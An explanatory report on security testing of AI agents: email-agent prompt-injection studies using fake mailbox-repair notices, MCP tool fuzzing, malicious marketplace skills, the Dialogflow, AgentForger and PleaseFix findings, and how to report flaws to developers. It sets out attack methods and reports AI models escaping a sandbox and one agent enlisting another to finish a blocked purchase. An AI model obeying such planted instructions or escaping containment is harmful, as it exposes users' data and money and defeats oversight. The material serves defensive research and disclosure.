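In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), academics in China and Canada, applied the two-account method to applications that connect a language model to a mailbox. They found 104 candidates on the software-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, and kept the 63 that had a working mailbox connection and could complete an ordinary task. Forty-one of these had at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. The researchers used their own mailboxes and chose the underlying models, so the results describe the products and not any particular customer's set-up.

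Their planted emails contained false technical notices about the state of the mailbox and presented the attacker's goal as a repair the agent had to make first. An agent could therefore carry out the attack while still appearing to work on the user's request.

The victim's mailbox held synthetic bills and contacts. A script sent the planted email from the attacker's account, allowed five minutes by default for the agent to act, and then checked for one of four effects. The researchers first tried all four on agents they had built with four common frameworks and six models, with 120 trials for each goal:

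| Attacker's goal | Evidence of success | Successes in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Steal private mail | The chosen synthetic email arrives in the attacker's inbox | 92 |
| Send phishing mail from the victim's account | A contact account run by the researchers receives it | 81 |
| Give the user a false answer | The agent's reply matches text fixed in advance | 95 |
| Damage the mailbox | At least ten new drafts appear, or chosen emails disappear | 85 |

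Overall, 353 of 480 trials succeeded (73.5%). The rate ranged from 57.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Four standard injection templates, which order the agent to do something else, succeeded in only 5% to 8% of trials against the same agents. A firm that tried only those templates would have judged the agents fairly safe.

In this part of the study, the researchers could read the models' reasoning, which let them sort the 127 failed attacks. In 48, the model ignored or doubted the false notice, or rejected the proposed repair. In 28, it refused or asked for permission. In 26, the agent lacked a tool or permission, the software failed, or the agent's behaviour did not match the success criterion. Those 26 are not evidence that the agent recognised an attack, but a tester who couldn't read the reasoning could easily have counted them as successful defences.

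Wu and colleagues tested the 63 applications only for theft of private mail, which they could test safely with synthetic messages and their own accounts. They paired every application with six models on Gmail, making 378 combinations, then ran GPT-5.2 with ten email services, making 492, and hijacked every combination.

The researchers repeated each attack until it succeeded, so that result doesn't mean every attempt worked. The Gmail tests took 696 attempts for 378 successes, or about 54% per attempt. The total of 870 combinations also counts the 63 pairings of Gmail and GPT-5.2 twice. Six of the applications require the user to confirm sensitive operations, and a real victim might have refused. The result is still serious, because the Gmail attacks took fewer than two attempts on average and an attacker can usually send a second email.

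The researchers reported their findings to 67 developers, four of frameworks and 63 of applications. Twenty-two acknowledged the risk, including all four framework developers, and the reports led to 16 CVE identifiers. The vulnerabilities were still unrepaired when the study came out, so Wu and colleagues withheld the CVE numbers and the developers' names. They also built a prototype defence that checks the true state of the mailbox with the email provider before the agent acts on a claim about it. It stopped all 480 attacks tried against it, but all were of the one kind it was designed to stop.

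### How many trials a 50% rule needs

Success rates matter most when a developer sets a threshold, such as OpenAI's requirement that a hijacking work at least half the time. In the email study, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the phishing email in 10 of 20 trials, exactly half.

Twenty trials are too few to fix the underlying rate with much precision. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed count. If *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* the number of trials and *z* is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the ends of the interval are:

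(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 20, this becomes (0.596 ± 0.239) / 1.192, so the attack might work anywhere from about 30% to 70% of the time. Fourteen successes would give an interval of 48% to 85%, which still includes rates below the 50% threshold. The lower end first passes 50% at 15 successes, where the interval is 53% to 89%.

Requiring 15 successes in 20 trials from every finder would be harsh, though, because an attack that really works 60% of the time would reach that mark in only about one series in eight. More trials help both sides, since 60 successes in 100 trials are enough to put the lower end of the confidence interval above 50%.

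The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that none affects another. The 20 trials in the email study don't quite meet these assumptions, because they combined five different emails with four frameworks. A finder who wants to satisfy a developer should repeat one attack on one product, decide the number of trials beforehand, and report all of them. Without a fixed number, a finder can keep running trials until the success rate of almost any borderline attack is briefly above the threshold.

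### Scanning many components at once

Testing one product thoroughly can take months, but many agents use the same kinds of components, and a program can examine hundreds of these in a row. Ananto and colleagues, also academics, did this with Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers.

The researchers started with 13,875 entries in a public catalogue. They removed duplicates, projects with fewer than ten stars, and code in languages ToFu could not handle, then tried to install and run the rest. Many servers needed a login or an outside service, or did not start. That left 273 working servers, which contained 3,405 tools.

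Each tool comes with a description, which the model uses to learn what the tool does and what input it expects. ToFu tests whether the tool behaves as described. For example, if a tool is described as opening files inside a workspace, ToFu sends it file locations outside the workspace and checks the result. Security engineers call this kind of automated testing with many varied inputs fuzzing. Ordinary fuzzing looks mainly for crashes, so it would miss a tool that opens the wrong file and reports success. ToFu therefore has 74 checks for specific kinds of misbehaviour. It tested each tool for 60 seconds.

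This produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers reproduced them, read the code and considered what each server was meant to do. They rejected 103 as not vulnerable and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs in 118 servers.

The bugs differ greatly in seriousness. In 115 cases the tool passed hostile text back without neutralising it, and in 58 an attacker could forge log entries. Another 64 gave access to files outside the permitted folder. Only three let an input run operating-system commands. The 43% share of affected servers applies only to fairly popular MCP servers that run without a login.

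ToFu sent hostile values directly to the tools and did not test whether an attacker could get a particular agent to send them. Ananto and colleagues have good reason to assume that an attacker could, since they showed in six agent frameworks that text a model merely repeats can run as a tool call. Still, a bug in a tool is only a potential route of attack until someone shows that an outsider can reach it through an agent.

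Other surveys balance depth and coverage differently. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a search of the code and records of 14,353 MCP servers for suspicious patterns. None of the servers were run, so the paper presents its results as risk indicators, not verified exploits. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that tests of 414 live servers on the public internet in July 2026 found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Live testing shows what is actually exposed, but permission is a harder question because the tests touch other people's systems. Follow-up is also difficult, because 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, between two rounds of measurement.

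### Traces of real attacks on ClawHub

Some firms look for attacks that criminals have already launched. OpenClaw users can extend their agent with skills, which are add-ons made of written instructions and sometimes code. They share these on a marketplace called ClawHub. In late January 2026, the firm Koi Security began examining all 2,857 skills there. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious and that 335 of these appeared to belong to one campaign.

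The campaign's skills looked like useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers or video summarisers. Their documentation listed an extra program to install first, and that program stole passwords and other data. Koi linked the skills through their nearly identical tactics, followed the download instructions to the attackers' servers and analysed the program it found there, which was a known password stealer for Mac computers that criminals rent out by the month. A few other skills worked differently, including two that hid a backdoor inside working code.

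Koi gave ClawHub the list of skills to remove and also published the list. Users needed to know what to delete, and the usual reason for an embargo hardly applied because the attackers already knew about the campaign.

Later counts were higher but do not agree. Koi raised its figure to 824 on 16 February, when the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The security company Antiy had already attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts by 5 February, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). One account had published 677 of them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) traces 81% of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub to two accounts. These totals are therefore a poor guide to the number of attackers. Publishing took little effort, as anyone with a week-old account could upload a single-file skill.

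The number of victims is even less certain. Ristig and Hill note that several skills from one attacker were among the most downloaded on the site, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes how the attackers inflated download counts and ratings. Download counts may also overstate the number of victims in TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, an August 2026 article about a family of skills with 1.7 million downloads. Those attackers first copied harmless skills and added the code that steals credentials later, so some of the downloads may have been harmless.

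Most of these attacks were of a familiar kind. *MalSkillBench* classes 87% of its sample as plain malware delivery, much like the malicious packages that have long been a problem in software libraries. Better resistance to prompt injection would do little to protect a user who installs the attacker's program by hand.

OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, scan published skills and rescan them daily. OpenClaw conceded that this was "not a silver bullet", according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills by October, according to its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Attackers still get through elsewhere. In November the firm AIR found fake copies of popular skills for coding agents in 487 public code repositories, most of which were copies of other repositories. One skill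 was still on offer in a marketplace, marked as having passed three security audits, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026).

### A test skill that strangers could install

AIR had demonstrated this weakness of audits in June 2026 with an experiment that reached the public. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs it from AIR's report and public records on GitHub. AIR wrote a skill that helped users design a web page, got it into popular marketplaces and advertised it. The skill contained no malicious code, but it sent the agent to an outside page for instructions. AIR controlled that page and changed it after the skill had passed its checks.

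The experiment proved that real marketplaces would accept such a skill and keep listing it, which a private test could not fully prove. But once strangers could install it, AIR no longer chose who took part. The skill file was still publicly available in September, when Hoppe examined it. AIR could have learned most of this without advertising the skill, by submitting it, installing it only on its own machines, changing the page and then withdrawing the skill. That would not have shown how many people would install it. The number of installs makes the report more alarming, but AIR did not need it to establish the vulnerability.

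### How much of the testing AI systems do

AI systems already write many of the attacks. In the email study, the model DeepSeek-R1 composed the planted messages, while scripts sent them and checked the results. The researchers chose the goals, defined success and selected the applications.

ToFu gives its language model a smaller role. The model reads each tool's description, selects suitable checks and suggests the first inputs, and conventional software does the rest. Without the model, ToFu still found about two thirds as many candidates. With all 74 checks switched on for every tool, it produced more than twice as many reports, and on tools that only this version flagged, over 90% of the reports were false. The model was therefore useful mainly for choosing which checks suited each tool.

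Ananto and colleagues also ran rival methods on the same 273 servers. Claude Sonnet 5, reviewing each tool once, flagged 119 servers and ToFu flagged 118, but only 71 servers appeared on both lists. Some of the model's extra findings may be false alarms. Others concern servers that ToFu could not test properly without a login, where reading the code has an advantage.

Another competing tool, VIPER-MCP, uses an AI agent to test suspected flaws, and it confirmed 11. Four of these were in tools that exist to run user-supplied code or commands, so the "exploit" was normal use. On another server, the agent tried only a harmless public web address and missed a flaw that ToFu found by trying hostile addresses. In both cases, the difficulty was judging what the tool was supposed to do.

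Human checking remains common for this reason. Koi wrote its post about the ClawHub findings in the voice of an OpenClaw bot and credited the bot with raising the concern and helping with the audit, but Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. The presentation is good publicity, but it leaves unclear how much of the analysis the bot did.

These studies probably understate what AI can do now. ToFu used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, whereas the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 carried out a whole intrusion. Finding and exploiting a weakness no longer requires a person at each step, but keeping a test within its limits is harder to automate. Even ToFu, which doesn't choose its own targets, triggered behavior in four servers that harmed the test computer or could have harmed it. One server deleted files outside its workspace, and another started new processes without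 limit. The researchers ran their tests inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain such damage, but OpenAI's models had escaped from the isolated environment they were running in.

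## How far a firm's findings can be trusted

A published finding usually claims that the attack works repeatedly, that a realistic attacker could get the access it requires, that it does the harm described, and that the flaw exposed many users. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a firm can prove one thoroughly while offering almost none for another.

The easiest claim for a firm to support is that its attack can be repeated. The firm can publish its steps and count its attempts, and the developer can run the attack before fixing the flaw. One demonstration is nearly enough for a conventional software error, but not for an attack that depends on how a language model responds. A recording of the only success in 30 attempts looks the same as a recording of an attack that works every time.

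Firms normally state what access an attacker needs to begin, since the developer needs this to reproduce the attack, but they can't show by experiment how easily a criminal would get that access. Readers can sometimes judge this better because they know who in their organisation holds a given permission. Testers can demonstrate what a hijacked agent will do, but the damage to a real victim depends on what the victim's accounts contain and how soon someone notices the attack.

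Readers usually have only the firm's word about exposure, but the firm has to guess how many customers had the vulnerable feature switched on, a number the developer knows. Two findings from July 2026, which had very different starting points, show that some of the four claims can have stronger support than others.

### An edit permission in Google's Dialogflow

Dialogflow CX is a Google Cloud service for building customer-service chatbots and voice assistants. Its Code Blocks feature lets developers add their own Python code to a chatbot. The data-security company Varonis reported in *Rogue Agent* (2026) that Google ran this code in one environment shared by all the chatbots in a customer's project that used Code Blocks, and that code from one chatbot could change how the environment handled the others. So someone allowed to edit a single chatbot could read the others' conversations and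 make them send messages, such as a request to log in again.

There is good evidence that the attack works. The attack did not depend on persuading a language model, and Google accepted the November 2025 report, issued a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Varonis tested only in its own cloud environment, as it should have. It wrote that the malicious change persisted but did not say for how long, which matters because Google's service adds and removes capacity automatically.

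Exploiting "Rogue Agent" required much more access than the name suggests. The attacker needed permission to update the conversation plans of at least one chatbot that could use Code Blocks. The Hacker News (2026) concluded that the realistic attacker was a malicious insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account, not a stranger on the internet.

Two outside sources support Varonis's broader point that a modest edit permission carried more power than it appeared to. Tenable, another security firm, found that people with permission to edit a Dialogflow agent's tools could run other cloud functions without explicit permission. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952* describes a similar flaw that let people who could edit an agent's web connections gain access across the whole project. An administrator might well give a contractor such permissions without realising how much access they allowed.

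Varonis demonstrated the theft of conversations and the false messages, but its claim that attackers could control "every agent in the same GCP project" goes further than its technical explanation, which covers only agents that use Code Blocks. Fadilpašić (2026) repeated the broader claim in the TechRadar article *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent*, writing that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the project.

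Varonis also called the attack "virtually undetectable". Google's logs did not record the altered file, but The Hacker News pointed out that the edit needed to set up the attack does leave traces, and Varonis explained how to look for them. Varonis was more careful in describing some credentials it obtained from the shared environment, writing that they belonged to a low-privilege account and would help an attacker further only if Google gave that account more privileges. The flaw has no CVE, so there is no public severity score to compare with Varonis's own rating of "critical".

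There is little evidence that many companies were exposed. Varonis wrote that 80% of the Fortune 500 use AI agents, but that figure covers agents of every kind, so it doesn't show how many companies had built Dialogflow chatbots with Code Blocks.

In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), a Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed the flaw and said that Google had fully mitigated it, had "no known indication of customer compromise" and required no action from customers. Varonis, however, wrote that both companies recommended an audit of past changes. The two statements are compatible if Google meant that customers were now protected without doing anything, since they would still need the audit to learn whether anyone had attacked them before June. Varonis was not aware of any real attacks either. Google was better placed to look for them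 but, like Microsoft after EchoLeak, did not explain how it had looked.

### A phishing link to ChatGPT's agent builder

ChatGPT's Workspace Agents can work in a company's email, chat and file storage, and run on a schedule. An employee creates one by describing it to an assistant called the builder. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, found that a link to the builder could contain instructions, which the builder carried out as soon as the page opened. Zenity named the flaw AgentForger.

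In the demonstration, one click on a link in a phishing email made the builder create an agent with access to accounts the employee had already connected, turn off approval requests and publish the agent. The builder also scheduled the agent to check every five minutes for emailed orders from the attacker.

A stranger could start this attack. Zenity Labs listed three conditions: the employee had to be logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have connected at least one outside account. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw* stresses that the employee also had to fall for the phishing email. All this is plausible in a company that has adopted the product. But each click gave the attacker one employee's access, whereas a single compromised developer account in Dialogflow could affect the customers of many chatbots.

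Repeatability is harder to judge here. The builder accepted the link automatically, a conventional web flaw that should have worked every time. A language model then had to complete a long list of steps, and Zenity Labs published neither a success rate nor the number of attempts. Zenity's press release of 23 July, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), mentions a dozen proof-of-concept scenarios, but they concerned what the forged agent could do once it existed, so they do not show that the builder created it reliably.

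Zenity says OpenAI accepted the report on 5 June, the day after receiving it, and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. The quick response suggests that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it does not show how often the attack worked. Removing that part of the link would have been sensible even if the later steps worked only one time in ten.

According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the forged agent in the demonstration mapped the organisation's staff and projects, found a board presentation and pay data, and emailed the attacker a database password from Slack. It also used the employee's Teams account to send colleagues to a fake login page, and Zenity tested a request to approve a $242,500 transfer. The demonstration is strong evidence of what such an agent would do if it had the access, but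 it doesn't show how often real Slack conversations contain passwords, or whether real colleagues would log in or pay.

Zenity's press release describes the agent as built "silently", and SecurityWeek called its creation invisible under certain conditions. The employee saw no request for approval, but the agent builder did open in their browser. Zenity Labs wrote that the attacker did not need the tab to stay open once the agent was live, but did not say what would happen if the employee closed it sooner.

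Zenity did not say how many organisations were exposed. Its press release's subheading includes any organisation using Workspace Agents, but the text below limits this to those with connected enterprise applications. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* adds that there is no evidence of abuse, but gives no source for this, and neither Zenity's technical post nor its press release says so. None of the three news reports quotes OpenAI, so their readers have only Zenity's account of how OpenAI responded.

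### Whether firms exaggerate

The firms that publish these reports sell protection against the attacks they describe, so critics can question their motives. Varonis ended its account by recommending two kinds of monitoring product and inviting readers to book a demonstration of its own product. Zenity published a separate page on how its products would detect a forged agent. Its co-founder Michael Bargury said of AgentForger that "existing security controls were never built to see it", a technical judgement that also gives readers a reason to buy a new product.

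Firms also tend to publish their successes. If a firm tests 100 agents and hijacks five, the public reads five alarming reports and hears nothing about the other 95. All five reports may be accurate, but they give a poor idea of how vulnerable the average agent is. The study of 63 email agents is more useful for that, since its researchers explained how they chose the products and counted every result.

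Some of the exaggeration comes from people or systems that later retell a finding. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined how an attacker "could potentially" turn an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform against its owner. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to write its summaries, has an entry on the same research. *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) classifies the research as an AI incident, on the grounds that it describes exploitation that directly leads to harm, but identifies no victim. Incident counts based on such a database may therefore include demonstrations.

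Defenders of the firms reply that developers can confirm or deny a finding and have good reason to contest a false one. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the researcher Aonan Guan reported an attack on Anthropic's code-review tool. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, received confirmation that it could, and raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4. Anthropic had no interest in making its own product look worse, so its review was a real check on the claim of harm.

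A developer's denial can be harder to interpret. XM Cyber found that users with few privileges on Google's Vertex AI could take over much more powerful accounts. According to BeyondMachines, Google regards the services as working as intended. Like Anthropic's answer about the Model Context Protocol, that position does not dispute that the attack works. Developers also have an interest in reassuring customers, so a developer's statement that no customers were harmed deserves as much scrutiny as a security firm's statement that all of them were at risk.

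Other people can reproduce a firm's work when the software is available to download. The Hacker News, for example, confirmed Manifold's forged click by reading the code of Claude for Chrome. But Dialogflow and the agent builder run on their developers' servers, so outsiders could no longer repeat the published attacks once the developers had fixed the flaws. Outsiders can still check whether the explanation makes sense and whether other firms have found similar flaws.

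False alarms would also damage a firm's reputation. Varonis has reported several flaws in Microsoft's Copilot, and Zenity demonstrated attacks on agents from several companies in 2025. Both need developers to take their next report seriously, which is a good reason to believe their technical findings. Concern for reputation does much less to limit exaggerated adjectives and market statistics, because a developer gains little by correcting those in public. In both July cases, the technical findings were sound enough for the developer to change its product, and the loosest wording was about how many organisations were at risk and how little anyone would notice.

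### The procurement agent that approved $5 million

None of these checks works on a story that names nobody. One such story, common in writing about AI agents, is about a procurement agent that approved $5 million in fraudulent orders. The fullest version is in *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, a page from the security-software company Stellar Cyber. Over three weeks, an attacker supposedly gave a manufacturer's agent helpful-sounding "clarifications" about its spending limits. These led the agent to treat any purchase under $500,000 as exempt from human review, and the attacker then placed ten false orders. Stellar Cyber did not name the manufacturer or cite a source.

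The Next Web calls the story a "documented case" but also cites no document. In its version, the attackers manipulated the agent's memory, and the real spending limit was $10,000. The article does not attribute the story to Zenity Labs, but it tells the story directly after a sentence about Zenity's research, so readers could easily assume that Zenity had documented it.

Web and news searches found no earlier source for the story. The dates on Stellar Cyber's page also make the story harder to trace. The page places the fraud in 2026 and cites research from as late as December 2026, yet advises companies to complete one measure by the first quarter of 2026. A teaser, Stellar Cyber's *Top Agentic AI Security Threats*, was online by 2 April and already described threats "in late 2026".

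The page also dates a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup to September 2026. By July, Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* was already describing a cautionary tale, told for years, that appears to be about the same fraud. Someone most likely changed the years in an older article. In that case, the procurement fraud may have happened before 2026, if it happened at all.

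The amounts don't quite add up either, since ten orders of less than $500,000 each must total less than $5 million, although that could be rounding. Elsewhere on the page, Stellar Cyber asks readers to imagine a procurement system that pays an attacker's front company, and describes another unnamed manufacturer that lost $3.2 million to fraudulent orders. The $5 million story could be a real fraud whose victim wanted to stay anonymous, or an invented example that someone later retold as fact. Without a named victim or a document, it should not count as a real breach.

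### A checklist for readers

- How many times did the firm try the attack, and how many attempts succeeded? If a language model had to cooperate and the firm gives no numbers, the success rate is unknown.
- What did the attacker need beforehand, such as a permission, a click or a connected account, and how many people could realistically provide it?
- Which harms did the testers produce, and which appear only after "could" or "if"?
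- Does the exposure figure count users of the vulnerable feature, or everyone who uses the product or AI agents in general?
- Did the developer confirm the finding in its own words, or does the confirmation come from the firm?
- Could whoever reports "no evidence of exploitation" have seen the relevant logs?
- If the report describes a real loss, does it name a victim or point to a document that someone else can check?

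## How a firm alerts the developer

After recording a working attack, a firm has to report it to an engineer who can change the product. The firm usually submits the report through a form, and the report often goes through another company's staff before it reaches that engineer.

### Finding the right contact

The simplest place for a firm to start is the security.txt file on the developer's website, if there is one. Many large developers take reports through a bounty platform, a company that hosts the form and may also check reports before passing them on. Anthropic uses HackerOne, while OpenAI and Perplexity use Bugcrowd. Smaller developers may offer only an email address. Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of AI companies had no reporting channel. In such cases, the firm can ask a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center to pass the report on.

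Having several reporting channels also causes trouble. Longpre and colleagues found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. OpenAI has one form for harmful content and another, on Bugcrowd, for security vulnerabilities. If a planted email makes an agent send abusive messages from the user's account, either form could be the right one. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know that such forms existed, and even fewer knew about coordinating bodies. Security professionals were more familiar with these bodies, which gives a specialist firm an advantage over a university group.

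### Twelve reporting systems compared

The team examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, coordinating bodies and databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 it also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, who commented on early versions of FLARE-AI, its own reporting system. The security researchers among them tested it by reporting real flaws they had found earlier. Fourteen of the experts were academics, nine worked for AI developers and three for bounty platforms. None of the listed organisations was a start-up like those that found EchoLeak or AgentForger, so the firms that publish the best-known attacks on agents had little direct input.

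The systems differ widely in how much they require and whether a finder can stay anonymous. These seven show the range:

| Reporting system | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
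| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |

The number of fields in a form only roughly indicates how much a recipient learns. By the researchers' count, OpenAI's seven fields cover 11 kinds of information and Anthropic's longer form covers 10, because a single text box can hold several kinds. A "yes" in the last column means that a system has some process for sharing or coordinating reports. Eight of the 12 systems do, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same vulnerability.

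The survey identified five problems. Finders struggle to learn where to send a report, what will happen to it, and whether they may stay anonymous or publish later. Organisations accept different kinds of flaw and classify them differently. Their forms collect different information and often omit details that engineers need. Recipients tend not to pass reports on, so the finder has to fill in a new form for every company affected. Finally, few systems warn finders that some evidence, such as sexual images of children, is illegal even to possess, and that attaching it to a report could be an offence.

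For agents, the missing details and the lack of sharing matter most. For example, recipients said they need to know whether the finder has published or is about to, because this affects how urgently they must act, but only the CERT and Google forms had a field for it.

### What a report about an agent should contain

Developers told the FLARE-AI team that to repair a flaw, they need to know the model's family and version and how the person was using it. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products, such as Cursor. Most reporting forms collected only the model's name or left people to enter the other details in a text box.

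An agent also has tools, accounts and permission settings. None of the categories the researchers used to compare forms was specifically for these, so a finder will usually have to put them in the description. For an attack like the earlier example, in which an email assistant forwards a fake bill containing a random code, a useful report would give:

- the product and its version, the model selected, and how the tester reached it
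- the tools and accounts connected to the agent, and whether it had to ask before using them
- what the attacker controlled at the start, and what the victim had to do
- the steps in order, with the planted text attached
- the number of attempts, each in a fresh session, and the number that succeeded
- proof from outside the agent, such as the coded bill in the attacker's inbox
- the time of each test and any session identifier
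- who else has received the report, and when the finder plans to publish

Including the version number can keep the developer from mistaking a new flaw for one it has already fixed. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, OpenClaw released version 2026.1.29 in late January 2026 to fix a flaw, found by the firm DepthFirst, that let a malicious web page take control of the agent. The following month Oasis Security published a different flaw with much the same result. If Oasis had reported only that a website could take over OpenClaw, the project might have closed the report as a duplicate.

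Session identifiers help most with attacks that work only some of the time, because they let the developer find the original test in its logs. An engineer who can't reproduce the attack may still be able to confirm that it worked once. Several developers asked the FLARE-AI team for a reliable way to collect these identifiers.

A firm should be cautious about saying what caused a behaviour. Academics consulted for FLARE-AI pointed out that outsiders often can't know whether a model's training data or its standing instructions produced the behaviour. The firm can offer its best guess, as long as it keeps the guess separate from what it observed.

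### From receipt to repair in one day

After someone acknowledges a report, the developer or its bounty platform triages it by checking whether it is credible, in scope and new, and deciding how urgent it is. The severity rating normally determines how soon an engineer sees the report.

Duplicate reports about agents are harder to spot than those about ordinary software, because two planted emails can exploit the same weakness in completely different words. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that such near-copies could flood a reporting system, and suggested comparing reports by meaning instead of looking for exact matches.

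OpenClaw's maintainers triaged and fixed the vulnerability in less than a day. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) explains that the agent's control program trusted any connection from the user's own computer, including one made by a web page open in the user's browser. The program did not limit password guesses from such connections, and once the page guessed correctly, the program accepted it as a trusted device without asking the user.

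Oasis sent the project the technical details, an analysis of the cause, and code that carried out the attack. The maintainers rated the flaw "high" and fixed it within 24 hours of receiving the report, according to SecurityWeek.

Several things made this case easier than most involving agents. The maintainers could run Oasis's code and see the result. The faults were in ordinary software, so nobody had to change how a language model behaves. OpenClaw is also open source, so Oasis could read the code and find the cause. The project could change that code without another company's agreement. Oasis Security called the speed impressive for a project run largely by volunteers. Small projects are not always so responsive. In the email-agent study, only 22 of the 67 developers contacted acknowledged the risk.

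The fix came in version 2026.2.25 and protected only people who installed it. Oasis published its account on 26 February and urged users to update immediately. It also used the post to recommend its own product for controlling what agents can access.

### PleaseFix: one attack through two companies' products

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in agent that can act on sites where the user is already signed in. In autumn 2025, Zenity Labs found that hidden instructions in a calendar invitation could hijack the agent when the user asked it to handle the meeting. In one demonstration, the agent read files on the user's computer and sent their contents to an outside server.

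Another demonstration involved 1Password, a password manager that keeps a user's logins in an encrypted vault. Perplexity and 1Password had announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought 1Password's browser extension to Comet. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* reports that the extension could stay unlocked for up to eight hours by default and would automatically sign the browser in to the vault's website. The hijacked agent could therefore open the vault, reveal a password and send it to the attacker.

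Zenity reported the file theft to Perplexity and, 12 days later, the password theft to both companies. It later published the findings under the name PleaseFix. Its timelines show how differently the reports progressed:

| | File theft: Perplexity | Password theft: Perplexity | Password theft: 1Password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report sent | 22 October 2025 | 3 November 2025 | 3 November 2025 |
| First reply from the company | 43 days later | 31 days later | 1 day later |
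| Company's verdict | Critical vulnerability | Vulnerability | Not a vulnerability in its product |
| First protections released | After 93 days | After 102 days | After 88 days |

Zenity first sent the file-theft report to Bugcrowd, which moved it to P1, its most urgent category, after 30 days. Perplexity contacted Zenity 13 days later, and the two set up a direct channel in mid-December. Zenity Labs tested Perplexity's first fix, found a way around it and reported this through the channel on 27 January. Perplexity started on another fix the same day, and Zenity confirmed the repair on 13 February, 114 days after its original report.

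Perplexity was already working on a fix when it first wrote to Zenity, so it may not have been idle during the long silence before that. But a finder that hears nothing can't tell whether the developer is repairing the flaw or has lost the report. Perplexity could have let Zenity know with a short acknowledgement.

### Who should hear about a shared weakness

1Password replied quickly, though it decided that it was not at fault. In their *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) call the problem an "ecosystem-level risk" and stress that nobody had broken the company's encryption or bypassed its security controls. This description is fair because the agent used an unlocked vault much as its owner would. 1Password still added an option to turn off automatic sign-in.

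1Password also had a reason to want the report, whoever was to blame. When customers worried about the partnership, it had assured them on its forum that "neither Perplexity nor Comet has access to your information". This may have been true of Perplexity's servers, but in Zenity's demonstration Comet's agent read a password from the vault.

A practical rule is to tell every company that could stop the attack by changing its own product. Both 1Password and Perplexity, which makes Comet, meet that test. According to Zenity Labs, the attack would have failed if the user had turned off automatic sign-in and required 1Password to ask before filling in a password. It would also have failed if Comet had kept its agent off 1Password's website. 1Password played no part in the file theft, so a report to Perplexity was enough. The calendar company could have done little in either case, since an email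 or a web page could have carried the same instructions. Telling it would have created another way for the details to leak before the repair.

The rule can also apply to companies that a finder might overlook. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later page on attacks against several AI browsers, describes how OpenAI's browser Atlas filled a victim's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address, but could not complete the purchase. Atlas then asked Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order, and Rufus did. Zenity says it reported this to OpenAI but does not mention telling Amazon. Amazon should have heard about it too, because it could make Rufus check with the customer before sending goods to a new address.

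When a finder reports to several companies, one may publish before the others have fixed the problem. 1Password published its advisory on 30 January 2026, two weeks before Perplexity released its protections against the password theft. Hall and Sen did not name Comet, which gave attackers less information, but they outlined the attack and mentioned calendar invitations as a possible route. Comet's users had to wait until 3 March for Zenity (2026) to name their browser. The finder should therefore try to agree a common publication date with all the companies, or at least agree what each may publish before the others are ready.

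Two reports did not produce complete protection either. Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions and made the agent ask for confirmation more often. But the setting that blocked the agent from chosen websites was off by default, as were 1Password's new protections. The OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026), an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, also notes that default settings left users exposed. Each company had given users a way to stop the attack, but most of the remaining risk fell on users who didn't know they needed it.

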